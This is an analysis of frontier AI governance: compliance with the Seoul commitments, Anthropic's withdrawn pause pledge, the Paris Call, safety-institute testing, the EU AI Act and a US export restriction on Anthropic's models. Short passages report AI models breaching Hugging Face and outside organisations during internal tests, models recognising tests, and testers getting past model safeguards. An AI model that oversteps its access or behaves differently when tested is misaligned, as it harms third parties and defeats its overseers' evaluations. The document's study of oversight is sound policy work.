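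By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. These were ten of the original 16 and two of the four that joined later, Nvidia and Magic. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

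Two of the eight companies had still not published a full framework by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence for its AI Safety Index until 3 June, found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The index covers only nine companies, so we can't use it to update the whole count.

METR's count is also generous, because it includes frameworks that omit part of what the companies promised in Seoul. Of the 12 frameworks, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore written the full Seoul promise into their own policies.

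In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. But they also found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them.

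### Whether companies do what they promised

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety pledges concerns an earlier pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, beginning in 2023. The Seoul text repeats all eight almost item by item. Ten of the 16 companies in the study also joined the Seoul commitments, nine at the summit and Nvidia in February 2025.

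The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a point wherever a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

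Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Those companies may still have protected their models, since they have good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same without one. The White House commitments did, however, remain in place after the administration that obtained them left office.

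Whether companies keep the Seoul promise to halt depends largely on who inside them can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that this was seldom clear. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt deployment independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so its thresholds were in effect non-binding.

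### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2, which METR examined in December 2025, set conditions for halting development and deployment. Two months later Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 and gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions.

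OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the four companies cited conditions that depend on their competitors. The argument for such conditions is that if one developer stops alone, a less careful rival soon reaches the same capabilities. Supporters of the American rollback make the same argument about China. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a collective pause, which would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

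The Institute's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost", and the Institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. They have a good argument, because Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023 and knew when it made the promise that it might lose market share by keeping it. The collective version of the promise may also never take effect, because the companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, and none has committed to pause first.

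It is less clear that Anthropic broke the commitment it made in Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model makes no exception for competition. However, the Seoul text allows companies' "approaches" to its three general outcomes to evolve if they publish their reasons, and it counts all the numbered commitments, including this promise, as part of those approaches. A company could therefore drop the promise and argue that it was still managing its risks effectively. Critics could reply that this reading makes the commitment meaningless, but the text does not appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

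Suppose a company discovers that its new model has crossed a threshold, that adequate safeguards will take four months to build, and that a competitor will release a similar model next week. The company could keep its promise and wait, or it could raise the threshold and publish an explanation. The explanation would be useful because legislators, journalists and the company's own staff could learn from it that a limit had moved, but it would not stop the company from selling the model.

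A promise of this kind restrains a company only if rewriting it has serious consequences, and so far the visible consequences have been small. Anthropic's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was C+ both before and after the change. Its framework still earned the highest mark of the nine companies, but that mark was only a B-, so the ranking reflects the weakness of the other frameworks as much as the quality of Anthropic's.

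Anthropic also continued to hold models back after it dropped the pledge. Two months later, in April 2026, it judged Mythos too dangerous for unrestricted release, and in June it released a successor to the public with added safeguards. A company may restrain itself because it fears lawsuits, government intervention or damage to its reputation, so it is hard to tell how much a written promise to halt was adding.

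### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company. The text also varies slightly. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

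Five of the ten companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had also made the Seoul commitments. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the three Chinese companies from the Seoul list are not among the ten. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign.

The developers that signed have promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They have also promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets companies that already admit outside testers continue as before, and lets others argue that testing would be inappropriate.

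The Call's commitment on shutting down models is firmer. Developers must have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a requirement the Effective Altruism Forum commentary had found missing from the Seoul text. But the Call does not specify when a company must use these mechanisms. It contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model, so it is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments.

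The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning on incidents. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The Call sets no deadlines, whereas California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident.

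In a passage that sounds much stricter, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This could reinforce oversight where such standards exist, but it offers little in a country whose government has withdrawn them, because a company there may have no national standard to comply with.

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted the absence of shared risk limits. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

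Macron argued for the Call by saying that AI already poses "real risks to our collective security" and that governments and companies must respond together. The Call adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. On this view, it is useful to agree on practical work before agreeing on limits. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results, and a public repository for those results. If these appear, buyers and regulators could compare models far more easily than they can from the Hiroshima reports.

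The Seoul commitments give reason for caution because eight companies missed the deadline by months. Mistral, one of the eight, was still being urged to publish a full framework in the summer of 2026. That November, it signed a declaration that names the Seoul commitments as one of its foundations.

### How a pledge can become enforceable

Legislators have already turned the central promise of the Seoul summit into law. Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, the summit made them generally expected, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish and follow one or risk a penalty. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But the California law keeps the pledge's main weakness, because a company still chooses its own thresholds and may amend its framework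 if it publishes a justification.

Making pledges legally enforceable may also encourage companies to promise less. A company risks little by making an ambitious pledge that nobody can enforce, but once breaking a pledge can lead to a fine, its lawyers will want fewer promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after SB 53 took effect. That may be a coincidence, because competition is enough to explain the decision.

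Contracts offer another route. A health ministry could buy a model on condition that the supplier keep to the framework in force at signing. If the company later deleted its promise to halt, the ministry could cancel the contract or claim damages. Some of the softer Seoul promises are already in written agreements. For example, signatories pledged to work towards sharing information, and Anthropic has an agreement to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum.

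Buyers can also pressure a company to loosen its restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. A government that is reducing its oversight is unlikely to demand strict safety conditions from its suppliers.

Finally, a company can face legal action if it misleads the public about its promises. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2011 Google settled charges that it had violated its own voluntary privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network, and agreed to 20 years of independent privacy audits. The following year it paid a $22.5 million penalty over charges that it had breached the settlement.

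The Commission could try the same approach with a developer that claimed to test every model for weapons risks but did not. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. Neither rule would have prevented Anthropic from changing its policy in February 2026, because both rules address deception and Anthropic published the new version openly.

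## Who can check whether commitments are kept

No body created by an international AI agreement can demand a developer's records, test its models without permission or send inspectors to its offices. Some of these bodies can read what governments and companies report, and a few government institutes test models when the developer agrees.

### From reading a report to inspecting a developer

Take a company's promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An outsider could check that promise at four levels:

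- Reading: the outsider studies the company's own account of its tests. A false account can look as good as a true one.
- Questioning: the outsider asks who ran the tests, on which version of the model, and what went wrong. Gaps and contradictions begin to show.
- Testing: the outsider runs experiments on the model. These reveal what the model can do, but not what the company knew or when.
- Inspecting: the outsider examines records and computers and interviews staff. Only an inspector could establish that the company ran its tests late, or that employees had used the model for months before anyone assessed it.

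Inspection matters because some failures leave no trace in the finished product. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, AI policy specialists complained that they could see little of how frontier developers reduce risks internally. One participant grew more alarmed about this after OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside tester who received the finished model a few weeks before launch would probably not have learned about the breach.

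| Body | Highest level of checking | Whom or what it checks | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD staff, for the Hiroshima reports | Questioning, rarely | Companies that choose to file | The company's participation |
| The convention's Conference of the Parties | Questioning | States and the EU | Entry into force |
| National oversight bodies under the convention | Inspecting, if national law allows it | Public authorities and companies | A national law with real powers |
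| The international network of AI safety institutes | Testing | Models | Public weights or the developer's consent |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Testing | Models, including unreleased ones | Public weights or the developer's consent |
| The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel | Reading | Available evidence | Nothing, but they cannot demand data |

### What the convention's bodies could demand

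Once the Council of Europe's convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about private companies as well as public authorities. If Ukraine ratified, for example, it would have to describe the "other appropriate measures" it has promised to take towards companies.

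The Conference can question a government about its report, recommend how to interpret the convention, discuss the effects of a party's declaration and hold public hearings. A developer could decline an invitation to a hearing, because the Conference has no power over companies. The convention doesn't give the Conference testing staff or set a penalty for a late or empty report. Parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention send examiners to one another's countries. The Conference will decide the format and process for its reports, and could include similar visits. But it must first adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so one reluctant party could block them until the others accept a weaker process.

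The EU has ratified the convention, but it does not owe a report yet, and there is no Conference to receive one. Even if the convention took effect in April 2027, about the earliest possible date, the Conference would have until spring 2028 to agree on its rules, and the EU's first report might not arrive until spring 2029. By then, developers would have replaced today's frontier models several times.

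The national oversight bodies could go further than the Conference, because a national law can let officials seize documents or enter a building. The convention doesn't list the powers these bodies must have. Until it enters into force, regulators have only the powers their own countries have given them. Afterwards, a Norwegian body could examine what an American company does in Norway but could not inspect the company's offices in San Francisco.

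### The network of AI safety institutes

Government scientists have much closer access to the models than treaty delegates would. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes or equivalent offices. The network started work in San Francisco that November with a slightly different membership. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

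In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the network's title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suits the American government, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. It also describes the work fairly, since the members mainly develop and compare ways of measuring what models can do. The network is not responsible for checking whether companies have kept their pledges, and it can't require a developer to hand over a model.

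The joint tests reflect this purpose. In the first, held in 2024, American, British and Singaporean scientists ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change a model's results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. It also found that when one AI model graded another's answers, people still had to check the grading. In 2025 the members turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and tested them for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Again, most of the lessons concerned how to test. A pass-or-fail result might not show why an agent had failed, so testers needed to read the record of its steps.

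Enforcement would depend on this work. If two institutes get different results from the same model, a company accused of crossing a threshold can cite the more favourable one. Agreement on methods is also limited to the members. China was not among the founders, and in July 2026 a Chinese research academy launched its own initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools, as Tanner and colleagues report. The two groups may measure the same risks in different ways.

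The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The American team got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts. It also tested o1 on 40 hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Three of the challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources for the tests.

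### How Britain's institute gets access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to unreleased American models through agreements with each developer. In 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was not legally binding, and access before release was patchy at first.

The detailed terms are mostly private, but OpenAI described some of them in September 2025. It had given British testers prototypes of its safeguards, the reasoning of its internal misuse monitors, and versions of its models without the usual refusals. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and the company fixed some of those weaknesses. Ordinary customer access and published reports would not have revealed the same weaknesses.

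The institute does not certify that a model is safe, and the developer decides whether to release it. The institute also keeps some of its methods and results confidential. This protects trade secrets and stops developers from tuning a model to pass, but it means the public often learns only that testing took place.

A developer could end the arrangement by not sending its next model. A written agreement might require notice or protect work already under way, but no British law would compel the company to continue. A company that withdrew would lose free expert help and probably attract bad publicity. Those consequences may be enough to deter a company that wants to look responsible, but they matter less to one that expects an embarrassing result.

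The US government could also end access. An export-control order like the one on Fable 5, which barred access by foreign nationals, would cover British government scientists unless the US exempted them. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July discussion said many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, were seeking reassurance that they could keep using US frontier models.

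Secrecy could have a similar effect without an outright ban. The June executive order sets up a classified process for deciding which models its voluntary access scheme covers, so a developer might be unable to tell a British tester why American officials were worried about a model. The US government has a reason to keep British testers involved, because their findings help American developers fix weaknesses, but Britain can't insist on it.

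### What expert reports can do without access

Two groups of scientists assess the evidence on AI for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. The other group is the UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

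Neither group can require a company to answer questions. They depend on research, published documents and what developers choose to share, so they can report that safeguards in general are unreliable, but they usually can't establish whether a particular company ran the tests it promised.

Neither makes policy recommendations. The UN panel's co-chairs refused to, arguing that recommendations would politicise its work on evidence. Without them, governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept the same findings, but they can also accept the findings and do nothing, even though the panel has warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The UN forum that discusses the panel's work also puts little pressure on governments. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

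Shared evidence has still influenced people who do have power. California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the July discussion also noted that the report's categories of risk, which include misuse and malfunction, appear in Chinese AI law and guide work there on tracking harms. Legislatures that start from an agreed description of a danger don't have to commission their own, and their rules become easier to compare across countries.

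The reports also help officials judge how far to trust a test. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is little guide to how it will behave in real use. An institute that knows this can design tests that are harder to recognise, or ask for access to the model's internal workings, though the developer may refuse.

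### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In the summer of 2026, frontier developers began to warn American officials about their models' progress in mathematics that might help break encryption, which keeps messages and payments private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google gave these warnings to the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether they all did.

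The public learned of the matter on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies had consulted the companies before concluding that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

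Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it. The prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

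The information therefore went from the companies to American security officials, and from them to a British counterpart. Neither the companies' statement nor Whitehouse's account, as Martin reported it, mentions the convention, the Hiroshima code, the summit commitments, the network of institutes or Britain's AI Security Institute. The classified channel presumably rests on the two countries' intelligence partnership, which dates from the 1940s and also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not the EU.

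A voluntary AI arrangement may have helped in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had testing agreements with all three companies, so their staff knew whom to call. The disclosure also fits the Seoul promise to share sensitive details with home governments. But the companies had strong reasons to report the weaknesses anyway, because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and both are now hurrying to replace it in their systems. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that they would report a danger whose main consequence for them was a delayed product.

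Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried less risk. In December there was a good case for secrecy, since publishing the methods could have helped attackers. But secrecy meant that most governments had to take the American and British assessments on trust.

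Even if both countries had been parties to the convention, it might not have required the United States to tell anyone else. Broken encryption would threaten privacy, so it seems to fall within the parties' duty to exchange information about significant risks. But they have to do so only "as appropriate", and they may leave out activities that protect national security.

### Foreign testers in place of a home regulator

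There is a reasonable case for relying on foreign testers, because federal testing in the United States was voluntary even before the government retreated from oversight. British scientists who test an American model with the developer's consent do much the same work as American scientists under the same kind of agreement. The British institute also answers to a different government, so a change of US president does not by itself end its work. Its testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed.

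In January 2025, the US federal government lost the right to receive test results whether or not a company wanted to share them. Foreign testers have no such right. They are most likely to get good access from developers that welcome scrutiny, but regulators need compulsory powers mainly for developers that don't. If a tester finds a serious fault but must keep it confidential, American legislators and customers can't act on the finding.

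Few countries could do this work. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous weaknesses, though that probably understates what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do. But if the United States has so few capable teams, most other governments can't expect to build one quickly. Those that have a team must work fast, since the June order allows American officials up to 30 days with a model and a foreign institute may get less. Several participants in the July discussion wanted assessment to continue after release because models change, but that would take more staff and longer access.

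A foreign institute also can't stop a release. It can warn the developer, its own ministers and, if its agreements permit, the public. British ministers have no frontier AI law they could use to block the model at home, and no authority over a launch in California.

American security officials seem to have more influence than the public rules give them. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain the legal basis, so the companies may have agreed voluntarily. They would have had reason to, because the government had already used export controls against Fable 5.

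If the account is right, Washington has kept more practical control over frontier models than its repeal of Biden's order implied. But other governments can't see which dangers the NSA looks for or what it lets through. An intelligence agency may pay more attention to a threat to encryption than to a model that endangers people abroad. Foreign testers could look for the dangers the agency neglects. If they found a serious one and the developer ignored them, their best hope of stopping the release would be to persuade American officials to act.

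## Rules in other markets that still reach the developer

A government can restrain a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling in its territory, without having to persuade the developer's home government. The European Union does this through the AI Act. A San Francisco company that offers a frontier model to European customers must assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and answer the European Commission's questions, regardless of which rules the United States has repealed. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. By early December, it had sent formal questions to developers but had not fined any.

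### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The EU makes a rule a condition of selling in its market. A foreign company changes its product to comply and, because making one version is cheaper than making two, sells the European version everywhere. Apple, for example, switched the iPhone to a USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, after the EU required one for phones sold in Europe.

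Bradford argues that one market's rules shape what a company does elsewhere only if the market is large, the regulator can enforce its rules, and those rules are stricter than the ones in other markets. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, and the company must be unable to treat that market differently at low cost.

Europe's market, with about 450 million people and high average incomes, is large enough for its rules to reach developers elsewhere. A developer that has spent billions on training wants to spread the cost over as many customers as possible. The AI Act is also stricter than American law. California lets companies decide how much detail to publish, while the European Commission can demand what they leave out.

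Enforcement capacity is the weak point of the EU rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for another 38 in the 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

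Most of the AI Act's duties apply when a developer offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A company that moves its laboratories to Texas must therefore still meet those duties if it wants to keep its European customers.

### Whether a developer can treat Europe differently

Companies can easily vary what they do with a trained model from country to country. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then restored access with age checks and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

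Training is much harder to divide by market. No company would pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe, so the model it tests for biological risks before a European launch is the same one it sells in the United States. If it protects the model's weights from theft to satisfy the Commission, everyone benefits from that protection. American customers get the benefit of this work without an American law. They may not benefit from a filter added on top of the model, because the company can switch it off outside Europe. American officials also gain no right to the information the company sends to Brussels, much of which is confidential.

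A developer could instead delay or withhold a model in Europe, but this makes sense only if complying would cost more than the lost sales. Risk assessments probably would not cost that much, because the leading developers already do much of the work. Developers would have a stronger reason to keep models out of Europe if the Commission made them wait months for approval, but the Act does not impose such a wait.

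### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the notice can be due before training ends.

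The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these duties cover, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

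A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sends it to the AI Office and submits a report on each new model. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Developers still define their own levels of acceptable risk, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can tell them their measures are inadequate.

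Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Christoph expects such companies to receive more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

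### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too.

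The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to address a systemic risk and make it legally binding. A company that promised to delay a model until it had built adequate safeguards could then not drop the promise by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

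Those break-ins led to the first specific inquiry. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

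Even if the investigations open soon, a penalty could take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An order to change how a company tests its models would still be useful after such a delay because it would also apply to newer models.

### Which functions European law restores

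For an American developer that sells in Europe, the AI Act makes up for more of the lost federal oversight than any of the international instruments does. It also goes beyond Biden's order, because it lets officials test a model and stop its sale. But these powers belong to the Commission, and their effects outside Europe are mostly indirect.

| Function | What EU law provides | What people outside the EU still lack |
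|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Risk reports for the AI Office, which can demand more | A right for their own officials to see the reports |
| Testing models | Evaluation by the AI Office or experts it appoints | A right to the results |
| Setting standards | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Common thresholds, which Europeans lack too |
| Stopping or penalising | Fines; orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order that covers their own market |
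| Responding to incidents | Mandatory reports to the AI Office | A duty to warn their own authorities |
| Giving remedies to people harmed | Complaints to the AI Office; product liability and general law | Compensation under EU law for harm elsewhere |

The Act applies to Chinese developers on the same terms, at least on paper. Publishing a model's weights for Europeans to download can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. In practice, a company with no European office or revenue has little to lose by ignoring the Act. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Such orders are less useful against published weights, because recalling a model can't remove copies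 people have already made.

The most serious gap in frontier oversight concerns models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend to the recent incidents. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

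OpenAI found that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models anyway. The Act's preamble offers some support, because it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps write the next commercial model arguably fails that test, but no court has ruled on this. Another possible defence for the companies is that both breaches happened before August, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

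The inquiry also shows how much European officials still depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

The Act generally doesn't apply to a model that its developer keeps out of the EU. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission could therefore question Anthropic or OpenAI about a commercial model but not about a version built only for the Pentagon.

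### American trade threats

The Trump administration treats European digital rules as an attack on American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

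It is hard to tell how much these threats have affected the AI Office. A regulator that holds back out of fear is unlikely to admit it, and an inquiry may be slow only because the office has few staff. But the Commission still sent formal questions to two leading American developers within three months of the Google announcement.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The United States can also stop a company from supplying its models abroad, as it briefly did with Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work.

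Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both versions for every customer. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

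The government had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic responded that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself in a dispute over its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests.

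According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government ended the restriction in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. In the meantime, the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give American officials more access to its most advanced models before release, and computing power for their tests.

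The US government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law that the government has used to restrict sales of chip technology to China, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

The AI Act can keep a model off the European market, but the episode shows that it can't make a company sell one there or make the US government allow the sale. If the United States withheld the most capable models from Europe for long, the Commission would lose its influence over them.

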